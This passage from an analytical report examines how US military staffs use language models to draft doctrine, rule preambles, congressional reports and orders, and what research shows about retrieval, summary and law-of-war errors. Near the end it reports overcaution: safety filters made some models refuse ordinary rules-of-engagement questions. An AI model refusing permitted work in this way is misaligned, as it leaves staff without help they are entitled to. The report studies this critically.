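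Wells would like AI to sort reviewers' comments, where he thinks a better tool might save writers a lot of time. The work is dull, and mistakes in it are easier to trace than mistakes in a draft because the original comments are still on file.

### When generated text becomes the authority

A mistake in a manual can mislead more people than one in a memo, because instructors teach from the manual, examiners set questions on it, and units base their own procedures on it, often for years. Wells, arguing for more current manuals, said that training should always be grounded in doctrine. If it is, soldiers will also be trained on any mistakes the doctrine contains. Faster revision would let the Army correct those mistakes sooner.

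Doctrine writers have confirmed that models invent sources and use old manuals, but no public account traces an error in a published manual to a model. The writers may be catching these errors in review, or nobody may have looked for them in published manuals.

A longer-term worry is that generated doctrine will feed the tools that help write more of it. Suppose a model suggests that a certain drone team normally needs three soldiers, and the line gets through review and into a manual. A writer at another centre uploads that manual to a stand-in expert, which repeats the number and cites official doctrine, and the writer puts it in a second manual. A third writer then finds two manuals that agree, though both figures come from the same guess. The number could also spread to higher-level manuals. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide* reports that newly published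 lower-level manuals are already prompting the Directorate to re-examine ideas in higher-level ones.

None of this requires retraining a model, because retrieval can use a new manual as soon as somebody adds it to the store. Training a model on doctrine is slower. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), the American company Scale AI trained its Defense Llama model on material that included military doctrine, the law of war and US-aligned policy. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a model trained on 336 military publications and claims 91 per cent precision for consistency with doctrine. Its figures need caution, since it puts those publications at 2 billion tokens, or about six million each, far more than a field manual contains. A high consistency score would also not rule out the drone-team error, because a model that repeated the manual's wrong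 number would be consistent with the manual.

Human authors have always copied one another's mistakes, so the loop isn't new, though models could make it faster and harder to notice. New evidence also enters the loop, because every week the Army adds reports from Ukraine, along with data from its own exercises. A writer who reads them can learn that the drone team needs five soldiers. The reports would be a weaker check on errors if observers also began drafting them with models. The loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it occurs in military doctrine, and writers who keep one sentence out of three generated paragraphs add very little to it.

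A record of which passages a model wrote would make the problem easier to study and fix, because staff could flag those passages or leave them out of the store. Defence ministries don't necessarily keep one. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November that a freedom of information request showed Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. If its doctrine writers work the same way, the ministry would have no central list of which parts of a manual a model had drafted.

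## How are models used to draft and review policy, reports and orders?

Staffs also use models to help write documents that are more binding than doctrine. The most formal are federal regulations, which can impose duties on contractors, military families and other members of the public, whereas most Pentagon policy applies only inside the department. A regulation is published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, after an explanatory preamble that can be longer than the rule itself. A manual from the Pentagon's Regulatory Division, dated 4 March 2026, covers how to draft these preambles with a model. It includes intake questions about the rule, a prompt, the expected outputs and the required reviews.

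### Preambles to federal rules

A rule's preamble explains what the rule does, why the agency is making it and what it will cost. In a final rule, the preamble also answers significant public comments on the proposal. If someone challenges the rule, a court generally judges it by the reasons the agency gave at the time. An invented fact in the preamble can therefore weaken the rule's defense in court even when the rule's text is sound.

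The Department of Defense's *Rule Preamble Template* gives a good idea of why anyone would want a model for this job. Drafters have to answer every section in full sentences, write for the general public, and explain terms in lay language. Where a standard response exists they have to use it, adding to it if the rule needs more explanation. A model can turn an officer's rough notes into that shape quickly, and probably more evenly than a dozen officers who each write one preamble every few years. (Press material and other public affairs work come under a separate Department of Defense instruction, which tells personnel to exercise appropriate judgement when they use AI.)

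Choosing a standard response can amount to a legal decision. For example, someone has to decide that a rule will not much affect small businesses before using the standard sentence that says so. The manual's prompt has the model recommend such determinations, including the three below. The model can also write the regulatory text.

| Determination | What the office has to decide | What follows from a "yes" |
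|---|---|---|
| Significance, under Executive Order 12866 | Whether the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, clash with another agency's work, or raise novel legal or policy issues, among other tests | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the rule before publication |
| Small entities, under the Regulatory Flexibility Act | Whether it would have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses, non-profits or local governments | The agency analyses those effects and considers alternatives |
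| Federalism, under Executive Order 13132 | Whether it would have substantial direct effects on the states or on their relationship with the federal government | The agency may have to consult state and local officials |

Suppose a rule makes 40,000 small contractors file a new form each year, and the form takes two hours at $60 an hour. The cost is $4.8 million a year, or $120 per firm. A model can calculate this and will probably recommend that the rule is not significant and that small firms would be little affected. But if most firms need a consultant who charges $5,000 to complete the form, the total passes $100 million and both recommendations are wrong. The model will miss the consultant's fee unless the action officer mentions it in the intake answers. The rule could also be significant regardless of cost if the form requires information that no agency has asked for before, because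 that might raise a "novel" issue, which a cost calculation can't detect.

Wrongly calling a rule insignificant is the more serious mistake, because the office may then avoid the review that would have exposed the error. The opposite mistake loses the office some weeks to a review it didn't need. Outside approval gives some protection, since OMB can disagree with an agency's label, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Regulatory Program* page lists approval by the department's own regulatory policy officer as well as by OMB. Those officials can judge a recommendation better if they see the reasoning and figures behind it. A finished paragraph gives them only the conclusion, worded as confidently as the text around it. An office could have the model list the facts that bear on each determination and leave the answer blank for a lawyer.

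When one person writes a rule and another explains it, the explanation often shows that the rule doesn't do what was intended. If a model writes both from the same intake answers, they will tend to match, even where the model misunderstood the officer. A reviewer then has to compare both with what the officer intended, which may not be written down anywhere.

### Reports to Congress

Congress requires the Pentagon to report on a wide range of subjects. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, showing that the number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Some of them probably get few readers. This helps explain why officials who want to show that models save time so often use these reports as their example.

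The most striking claim is Emil Michael's, that a model can cut the time a report takes from 200 hours to five. According to the transcript of the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), he was listing things that ordinary employees might do on GenAI.mil and spoke as if he were one of them. This employee has to "report to Congress every year on this thing", loads all the papers and has the model write a draft. Michael named no report or office and didn't say that anyone had timed the work, so his figures read more like an illustration than a result.

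When the moderator, Dan Patt, then asked about hallucinations and about staff who outsource their work to the model, Michael pointed to the training, which he described as an hour-long session with Google. He didn't say who checks a generated report, or against what. He also said the risks were tolerable because these users were average employees, not people fighting a war. Desk work does differ from combat, but legislators may use a report to Congress to decide whether a programme gets another year of funding.

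Jacob Glassman, who works in the same part of the department, described a team that had lost people but still owed Congress a report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He said he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could, and about a week later they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He didn't identify the report.

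The team may well have been right, since they knew the earlier reports and models are good at structure and plain sentences, which make a long official document easier to read. But they were judging their own work for a boss who had told them to use the tool and who described his leadership as "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. The committee that asked for the report is the one whose judgement counts, and Glassman quoted nobody from it. Rogelberg concluded that it was still unclear whether the department's AI-assisted work was any good, and the department didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

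Glassman's strongest argument was about staffing. The department had lost people through the Deferred Resignation Program, a federal scheme that paid employees to leave, and the war with Iran had given those who remained more to do. Without a model, a short-handed team might have sent Congress a thin report or sent it late, so it isn't quite fair to compare the generated report with an ideal one. But the people who left were also the ones who might have noticed a wrong figure, and although a model can do some of their typing, it can't replace their memory of what the programme did last year.

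Outdated facts are a particular risk in annual reports, because the obvious source to give the model is last year's report, and much of it will still be true. Suppose it says that a radar has completed nine of 12 tests. If nobody uploads the newer test results, the model may repeat that number in this year's report. As with an outdated manual, a checker who traces the sentence will find a genuine source and may stop there. Someone still has to ask the radar office for the current number, which takes as much effort as it did before models existed.

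### Orders

Michael's list also includes orders. He told the Hudson Institute audience that producing them in a conflict is a multi-week process "with tons of paper", and asked how the department could do it in an hour. That was a project's goal, and he didn't claim that any headquarters had reached it.

The GenAI.mil Task Force embeds with units and works on such tasks. It is already streamlining work at the XVIII Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The 101st Airborne Division belongs to the same corps, and three officers who served on its 3rd Brigade's staff described for the Modern War Institute how they produced a brigade order during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

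The staff talked for 20 minutes while a transcription tool recorded them, and the intelligence and fire support officers added detail in their own fields. Thirty minutes later, a model that had learned the structure of Army operations orders had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the correct format.

This task suits a model about as well as any could. An Army operations order always has the same five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal), so the model mostly has to sort what people said into the right places. The source is short, perhaps 3,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and the officers who spoke are still in the room and best placed to check the order.

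The model can still make mistakes. An officer who sets a river crossing for four o'clock may move it to five a few minutes later, after the artillery officer objects, and the model has to use the new time throughout the order. Omissions are harder to notice. If nobody mentions fuel in those 20 minutes, the format still calls for a paragraph on sustainment, and a model trained on many orders can write one that looks normal, whereas an empty paragraph would have prompted someone to ask about fuel.

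In *The Army Builds an AI-Enabled "Drone Contact" Layer for Combat*, Siegel reports a similar account from Col. Ryan Bell of the 101st, who claimed that orders in his own unit's exercise came out about 72 hours ahead. Normally, he said, a brigade publishes its order at about the time the opposing force sends out its reconnaissance, and the battalions below then struggle to plan at all. The Army's rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates, so a brigade with 96 hours until an attack should finish in 32. If a model helps it do so, the hours saved go to the people who have to dig positions and rehearse, which is more useful than most of the savings claimed for office work.

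Bell said the extra time let his battalions add obstacles and build a defence that held. This is one exercise, described by a senior officer of the unit that fought it. The unit was also trying out drones, robots and new formations, and nobody ran the same battle without the model. I expect having the order earlier helped, but the exercise can't show how much.

 

Bell found models helpful for mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what its task involves, but said they are "not good for developing courses of action". He attributed this partly to their poor grasp of three-dimensional space, and said that planning needs a skilled staff who understand how the Army fights. In both accounts, people did the planning and the model wrote it up. Michael's figure of an hour is plausible for the writing, but not for a process that takes weeks because commanders are choosing between plans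 and other headquarters have to agree.

### Searching for content to remove

Staffs also use models to review what they have already published. WIRED reported in 2025 that the Army's Training and Doctrine Command was using CamoGPT to find diversity-related content in its training material for removal. This kind of task is common in staff work, where junior staff often have to apply a senior official's loosely worded standard to thousands of pages on a short deadline.

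The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-01* (2025), dated 24 January, gave every office that owned an Army publication five days to review it and report whether it contained material on diversity, equity, inclusion or accessibility. The office then had 15 days to remove what it found. Commanders also had to review their training material with their legal advisers.

The directive does contain a definition, which covers policies and programmes "implemented directly in response to Executive Order 14035", President Biden's 2021 order on diversity in the federal workforce, and excludes equal opportunity programmes and the prevention of sexual harassment and assault. This is narrower than "anything about diversity", but it depends on why a policy exists, which the text often won't reveal. A lesson on treating fellow soldiers with respect might date from 2022 and respond to the order, or it might repeat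 a lesson from 2009. A model given only the lesson lacks the information to distinguish these cases, and will probably classify the lesson by whether it sounds like diversity training instead.

People had the same difficulty without any model. When the Pentagon ordered the removal of online content that promoted diversity, officials circulated a list of 59 words to help find it. Texas Public Radio (2025) reports that the list included "respect", "dignity" and "history". In the same weeks the Air Force stopped teaching recruits about the Tuskegee Airmen, the first Black military pilots, and the women pilots of the Second World War, then reversed itself. According to MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025), commands interpreted the order in many different ways, and some pages about the Tuskegee Airmen were still missing after officials had said they were protected. The Pentagon's chief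 spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that "history is not DEI" and promised to correct mistakes quickly.

None of that is evidence about CamoGPT, but it does suggest what a model could add. A model can use the context around a word, so it should do better than a list that flags every page containing "history". One model with one prompt should also be more consistent than dozens of commands interpreting the task separately. That consistency also makes a misreading more harmful, because the model will apply it to every document in the collection, while a single command's misreading affects only its own pages.

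Even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 passages meet the standard for removal, and a model catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 190 passages correctly and 490 wrongly, so 72 per cent of what it flags should stay, and it misses ten passages that should go. If a person spends five minutes on each flagged passage, the review takes about 57 hours, compared with 833 hours to read everything. That is a large and worthwhile saving, provided someone does the review. If the staff delete whatever the model flags, they lose 490 passages that they had no instruction to remove.

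The example also assumes that somebody knows which 200 passages meet the standard. If the standard is vague, two careful officers may disagree about many of them, and the model then has no fixed error rate to measure. Before running the search, a staff could have several people judge the same hundred passages. If they agree on only 70, whoever issued the order needs to clarify the wording, because a better model won't resolve the disagreement.

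Wrongful removals are also hard to notice afterwards. At the Hudson Institute event, Joe Kochan, who runs the National Spectrum Consortium, an industry group, complained that a government office had installed a language model for cybersecurity that was stripping attachments from emails to him. The sender didn't know the attachment was gone and asked Kochan whether he had received it. Nobody is likely to ask about a deleted lesson in that way, and a new recruit doesn't know which lessons used to be in the course.

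### What the time savings amount to

Michael's claim is specific enough to test with arithmetic. Suppose a report to Congress contains 300 checkable claims (figures, dates, quotations and statements about what a programme has done). Checking them at five minutes each would take 25 hours, five times as long as Michael allowed for the whole job. To finish in five hours, a person would have to check one claim a minute and spend no time on the draft.

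The table also includes work that a count might leave out. All its numbers except the five and the 200 are illustrative assumptions.

| What the count includes | Hours with a model | Saving against 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The five hours that Michael gave | 5 | 97.5% |
| Plus checking 300 claims at five minutes each | 30 | 85% |
| Plus correcting 30 wrong claims at half an hour each | 45 | 77.5% |
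| Plus 60 hours collecting figures from other offices | 105 | 47.5% |

If the old report really took 200 hours, a staff could check every claim in a generated draft properly and still finish in a small fraction of that time. But the 200-hour figure is doubtful. If it includes weeks of chasing other offices for data and the five-hour figure doesn't, the two figures cover different work. Staff may also have checked facts as they wrote, because they had to look each one up anyway. When a model writes the draft, looking up the facts becomes a separate step that is easier to skip.

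The saving is also modest relative to the department's size. If the department saved 195 hours on each of the 1,400 reports, the total would be 273,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 150 people. The department employs roughly three million.

Glassman doubts that anyone will have "cold, hard metrics" for gains like these, and compares the task to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. He has a point about the effect on a whole workforce, since word processors changed what people wrote as well as how fast they wrote it. But a single report is much easier to measure, because it has a start date, a signature and a handful of authors who could log their hours.

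To measure a model's effect fairly, the department would count everyone's hours from the day the task arrives to the day the official signs, including time spent on prompts, discarded drafts, checking, corrections and reviewers' comments. It would assign similar reports to teams with and without a model, preferably at random, because an office that volunteers for a trial is likely to pick the report that suits it best. It would also count the errors that readers find later. To compare quality, it could ask the committee staff who receive an annual report to rank the last five editions without telling them which ones a model helped to write.

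Calendar time needs to be recorded separately from hours worked. Glassman's team took "about a week", which could mean 40 hours by one person or 200 by five. The difference is even larger for orders, because a headquarters may spend months on an exercise order while its writers mostly wait for other units to send their parts. Fewer writers and an earlier finish would both be gains, but neither would show how many hours of work a model replaced.

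Waiting takes up most of the time needed to issue binding policy. If a model cut the first draft of a Pentagon instruction from 40 workdays to ten, the 160 workdays that follow would stay the same. The total would fall from 200 workdays to 170, a saving of 15 per cent.

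## How do summaries and retrieved answers go wrong?

A model can mislead a staff without inventing anything. It can answer from a cancelled official document, or state a rule correctly but leave out the sentence that limits it. Most measurements of such errors come from law, medicine and civil regulation, so they are better evidence of how the errors arise than of how often a military staff would encounter them.

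### Superseded editions

Retrieval ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question, so a cancelled instruction on travel claims can still rank high when someone asks about travel claims. The notice that cancelled it may be two lines long and barely mention travel, so it ranks far below the instruction.

Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, gives an example from software. An engineer asks whether a flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The original report of the flaw matches the question almost word for word, but the release note announcing the fix uses different words and ranked 420th in a store of 2,300 documents. If a retrieval system passes the model only the top k passages, and the passage in force ranks below them, the model never receives it, so a better model can't fix the problem.

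Bacellar tested this on three sets of real records. A search passed only if its results supported the right answer and included a later replacement for any replaced document they contained. Ordinary similarity search passed in 27 per cent of cases for security advisories, 17 per cent for overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6 per cent for drug records. Adding a step that looked for later documents on the same subject raised those figures to 98, 93 and 77 per cent. The study is a single-author preprint and covers fields where the replacement tends to be worded very differently from the original. A new field manual usually resembles the old one, so the gap would probably be smaller, but both editions would then score about the same and the model may receive either.

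Models also retain old rules from their training. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on 115 questions about German statutes that changed after their training ended. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid, but until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter. The table gives the share of questions on which ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks.

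| What the model could use | Outcome | Reasoning | Legal basis | Version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its training only | 40% | 0% | 3% | 14% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 3% | 17% |
| Statutes filtered by date, found by similarity | 83% | 50% | 47% | 75% |
| Statutes filtered by date, found through the table of contents | 83% | 46% | 48% | 73% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so 40 per cent without any correct reasoning is no better than guessing. One model generated the questions, legal experts rejected more than half of them, and another model graded the answers. A lawyer who regraded 192 answers mostly agreed with the grading model, but least often about the legal basis, so the scores for legal basis are the least reliable.

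An answer can also be wrong because it relies on the newest edition of a rule when an older one applies. An officer investigating a 2023 accident, for example, needs the safety rules that were in force in 2023. Prior and colleagues tested this too, using questions whose facts fell under an older version of the law. On questions involving a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35 per cent of the time unaided, and about 80 per cent of the time when the software supplied only the law in force on the relevant date.

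### Rules without their definitions or exceptions

Retrieval works on short passages, so it can separate a rule from the text that governs it. Suppose an instruction requires units to report the loss of a "sensitive item" within two hours, and its glossary, 40 pages later, lists night-vision goggles as sensitive items. A soldier asks what to do about lost goggles. If the search finds the two-hour rule but not the glossary, the model may interpret "sensitive" in its everyday sense, exclude the goggles and recommend the ordinary five-day report.

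*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that follows references from one provision to the next, but the model still tended to find the main provisions in a chain and miss the neighbouring ones. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) examined 40 compliance gaps that its system had missed. In 29 per cent of them, identifying the duty required following at least three cross-references, and in another 35 per cent the text implied the duty without using a verb such as "must".

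Giving the model the whole rule helps but doesn't guarantee a correct reading. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules with exceptions to exceptions, in the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. When the researchers reran the seven failed cases ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong. In all seven cases, the model rejected someone who qualified under an exception.

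By April most of those failures had disappeared and the error rate had fallen from 10 per cent to 1.5 per cent, although the model's name hadn't changed. A staff therefore can't rely for long on its own tests of a model that the vendor updates without notice. The researchers' company sells a rule engine that competes with language models, so they had an interest in finding fault with the models. They still reported that one model, GPT-5.4, matched their engine on a separate set of 20 hard cases.

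### Summaries that lose their qualifiers

An exercise report might read, "The two platoons that moved at night lost fewer vehicles." A model could summarise this as "Moving at night reduces vehicle losses", which turns an observation about two platoons into a general claim, or as "Units should move at night", which turns it into advice.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for findings about particular groups that became general statements, past tense that became present, and descriptions that became recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with those experts had written for other doctors.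 The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised summary. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts, so the fault isn't common to all models. The count of overgeneralised summaries also includes some with harmless changes, since changing "was" to "is" doesn't always mislead readers. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models on GenAI.mil today.

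*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The material included very long documents and European Union legal texts. Three people rated each set of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but those from GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

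The models' summaries read better than the human-written ones but were somewhat less faithful, which can mislead a reader who takes smooth prose as a sign of care. The gaps are modest, though, and a tired staff officer may write a worse summary than the people whose work Liu and colleagues used. The ratings also don't show how often a summary dropped a condition that would have changed someone's decision.

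The task probably determines whether current models mostly add things or leave them out. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one person scored 51 pairs of outputs from a test of clinical-trial summaries for different audiences. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55 on a scale where 3 is fully faithful. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports nearly the opposite for set questions about research papers. Compared with the experts, GPT-5 made 67 omissions and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 68, but neither invented anything. Many of the omissions were minor, though those about research methods mattered more. Both tests are small, but they suggest that "List every exception in paragraph 3" is a safer request than "Summarise this for the troops".

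### A three-sentence rule

A Marine Corps message of January 2026 contains a short rule of the kind that staffs summarise every day. Paragraph 3.a of the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) has three sentences:

1. All Marines, civilians and contractors may use GenAI.mil, on the condition that they use government-furnished equipment.
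2. The platform is approved for controlled unclassified information.
3. It is not approved for personally identifiable information, protected health information or classified information.

A model might reduce this to "Marines, civilians and contractors may use GenAI.mil on government equipment, including for controlled unclassified information." The summary is true and keeps the condition, but it leaves out the exception.

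Suppose a sergeant has a spreadsheet with the names, birth dates and overdue medical appointments of 40 Marines, and wants a model to draft the reminders. The file is marked as controlled unclassified information, as personal and medical records often are. If he relies on the summary, he will upload the file, because it has the marking the summary mentions. But the paragraph itself requires him to remove the personal and medical details first, or write the reminders himself. Its third sentence makes an exception to what the second allows, so a reader can't infer the exception from the other sentences.

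The original paragraph supports every claim in the summary, so checking those claims against it won't expose the error. The checker also has to go through the original and ask what happened to each sentence. This takes longer, and for a 60-page instruction it uses up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

### Two rules merged into one

Two services' rules on the same subject use similar vocabulary, so a search will often return both. Imagine that the Army requires a battalion commander to sign a risk assessment for drone flights above 400 feet, while the Marine Corps requires a company commander to sign one for every flight. A model that receives both rules might write that a company commander signs the assessment for flights above 400 feet. Each half of that sentence has a source, but an Army unit that followed it would get the wrong commander's signature, and a Marine unit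 would fly at or below 400 feet without the signature it needs.

Coalition headquarters run the same risk with national rules. The evidence on how often it happens is limited and indirect. In *ComplianceNLP*, 21 per cent of the missed gaps existed only under one country's version of a regulation. A staff can reduce the risk by having software label each passage with its issuing body, and by asking about one service or country at a time. The label doesn't help with a joint unit, where someone first has to decide whose rule applies.

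### Real documents cited for the wrong thing

Suppose a model drafts a memo telling commanders they must inspect barracks every month, and cites paragraph 4.2 of an instruction. The instruction exists and paragraph 4.2 is about barracks inspections, but it says commanders "should" inspect every three months.

This happens because a model usually generates the citation along with the sentence. It can blend a retrieved passage with something from its training and attach the passage's citation number to the result. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tested commercial research agents, warns that working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors and give readers false confidence. In the German tests, too, ChatGPT-5.1 with date-filtered statutes reached the right outcome on 83 per cent of questions but earned full marks for its legal basis on fewer than half.

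Software can check whether a passage supports a claim. In *ComplianceNLP*, an automatic checker agreed with human judges on about 92 per cent of 200 samples. Of the 16 disagreements, 62 per cent involved a neighbouring provision, such as Article 25(1) instead of 25(2), and 25 per cent involved the difference between "should" and "shall". Sixteen cases are too few to generalise from, but both kinds of mistake would matter in Pentagon issuances, where the verb determines whether an action is mandatory.

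### Official text mixed with the open web

The Pentagon's launch announcement claimed that grounding GenAI.mil's answers in Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucination. An unnamed defence official disagreed in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), calling the default use of stored web pages "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn this off, but nobody had trained them to. Earlier military tools had relied on document sets compiled for the purpose.

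The results from Prior and colleagues fall between those two positions. On the recently changed statutes, web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's share of correct outcomes from 24 per cent to 63 per cent, but raised ChatGPT-5.1's by only seven points. Both models reached at least 83 per cent with a curated set of statutes. On questions about older law, web search slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score, from 50 per cent to 47 per cent. Web results favoured recent material, so models using them did noticeably worse on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones.

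Web search is therefore often better than a model's memory but worse than a maintained library. If a soldier asks about uniform rules, the model might combine the current regulation with a retailer's page that quotes the 2021 edition. According to DefenseScoop, Google places markers beside content from the web, which helps readers who check where each sentence came from. But the finished memo may combine the two sources in one paragraph without the markers.

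### Which fixes help?

Version control is the most effective protection against using superseded editions. Someone keeps a register of when each document took effect, when it lapsed and what replaced it, and before each search the software removes any document not in force. When Prior and colleagues switched off their date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially. But their software took the relevant date from the wording of each question, and staff officers rarely write "as of 3 March". Even when given the right statutes, ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for applying the correct version only about three-quarters of the time.

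Partial replacement is harder for the register to handle. The U.S. Marine Corps message cancels one from October 2024 but relies on a February 2025 message for the duty to verify a model's output. A system that keeps only the newest message on a topic would delete a rule that is still in force. A register also can't record a change that nobody has linked to the old text, such as when a signed memorandum alters a policy without naming the instruction it affects.

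A central register doesn't protect users from their own old files. Silas Schaeffer reviewed the portal again after a few months and wrote in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* that its agents could draw only on public sources or uploaded files, which left users to choose the edition. Moving the GAMECHANGER policy search into GenAI.mil should help, but the CDAO didn't explain in its announcement how the search would treat cancelled editions.

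Quoted passages with paragraph numbers make wrong citations easier to catch, if the software copies the words from the store rather than having the model retype them. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), a test of retrieval over maintenance procedures, found that having the sources on hand was important for validating answers and filling in missing steps. But a system could quote the first two sentences of paragraph 3.a perfectly and still send the sergeant's spreadsheet to the wrong place. Showing the whole paragraph, with the definitions of its terms, is safer, but it gives people more to read and only works if they read it.

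A stricter prompt is the easiest fix, but it is unreliable. Besides the accuracy prompt that backfired, Simpson and colleagues tried instructing the model to consider each exemption separately. This cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 65 per cent. Staff who write a prompt to fix one kind of error should retest the questions that the model previously got right.

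The last fix is for the system to decline to answer when it finds nothing. Models don't do this reliably on their own. Prior and colleagues gave their models a set phrase to use when they lacked the information. In the test on the 115 recently changed statutes, with no outside text supplied, Claude Sonnet 3.7 used the phrase 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that models given incomplete fire-safety regulations often produced unsupported answers when they should have declined. In the hardest version of the maintenance test, with a vague question, no context and no answer in the store, 72 per cent of the replies were wrong and 20 per cent were incomplete. The model had often adapted the procedure for a similar fault. That may be useful to a mechanic, but an officer has no authority to act on a rule that covers only a similar case.

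Software can enforce a refusal by returning nothing unless some passage scores above a set threshold. This prevents answers based on irrelevant text, but it doesn't screen out the sergeant's summary or a cancelled manual, because both closely match the question. A refusal can also mislead a reader who takes "nothing found" to mean that no rule exists, when the rule may be in a memorandum that nobody added to the store.

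## How well do models know doctrine and the law of war?

Even with retrieval, a model needs some knowledge of the subject to read a passage correctly. Researchers have begun to measure that knowledge with exams. The better models get more than 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, but models wrote most of the questions, and the results look worse when a model has to act on a rule instead of picking it from a list.

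### An exam on law, force and ethics

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 519 three-option questions to about 20 models (they state 21 but report results for 20). The questions come from the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, a Marine Corps course text on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers matters such as financial disclosure. Their copy of the ethics regulation includes amendments only up to 2011, so a model could lose marks for answering according to a later rule.

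One question is about what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm isn't excessive in relation to the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The other options are that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful and that nothing limits it.

Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote a third of the questions. The researchers gave them the exact text of a rule and told them to use nothing else. Software then compared the 545 questions by meaning and removed 21 near-duplicates. Human reviewers checked that the source supported the right answer and ruled out the others, and dropped questions on which they disagreed. Johns and colleagues don't report how often reviewers disagreed, though the totals suggest that five questions were dropped at this stage.

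The results don't suggest that models gained a large advantage from writing some of the exam questions. DeepSeek V3, which wrote none, scored 94.8 per cent, within a point of the leaders. GPT's questions produced the most wrong answers and Gemini's the fewest.

I worry more that the questions may be easy to guess. In all three examples the paper prints, the right answer is the longest, mostly because an accurate legal statement needs qualifications, so someone who knew no law could get all three right by choosing the longest option. Three examples can't show how common this is among the other 516 questions. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, scored 89.6 per cent, less than six points behind the best models, as you'd expect on a fairly easy exam.

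Guessing also inflates the scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random from three options, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/3, which gives k = (3s − 1)/2. By this formula, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which shared the top score of 95.4 per cent, knew about 93 per cent of the answers, and Mistral 7B, which came last with 81.1 per cent, knew about 72 per cent. A model that can rule out one absurd option before guessing knows even less than the formula implies.

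The order of the leading models means little. The top nine are within 1.5 points of one another, and with 519 questions, chance alone can shift a score of about 95 per cent by almost two points in either direction.

Many of the models were also small or old. Johns and colleagues favoured open models of around ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because armed forces may want to run them on equipment in the field. Several of the commercial models were cheaper versions, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Johns and colleagues tested no version of Grok and none of the largest models of 2026, so their exam is weak evidence about the products on GenAI.mil, which may well score higher.

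Models did best on rules with clear conditions, such as weapons control status, an order that tells a unit how freely it may fire. They did worst on the treatment of detainees and prisoners and on what the exam calls operational moral reasoning, where even the stronger models lost marks. Johns and colleagues think models are better at recognising facts in a scenario than at weighing competing duties. That's plausible, but the exam's 12 categories average only 43 questions each, so two wrong answers lower a typical category score by nearly five points.

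The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to answer or gave anything that didn't match A, B or C. Six models produced 33 refusals in more than 10,000 replies. The researchers attribute these to safety filters that react to terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", which would be a nuisance for staff who use those terms every day. But their definition also includes replies in which a model discussed the question at length without choosing a letter. The reporting also contains an error, because the text describes DeepSeek R1 refusing questions in nine categories while the table lists only seven refusals for it.

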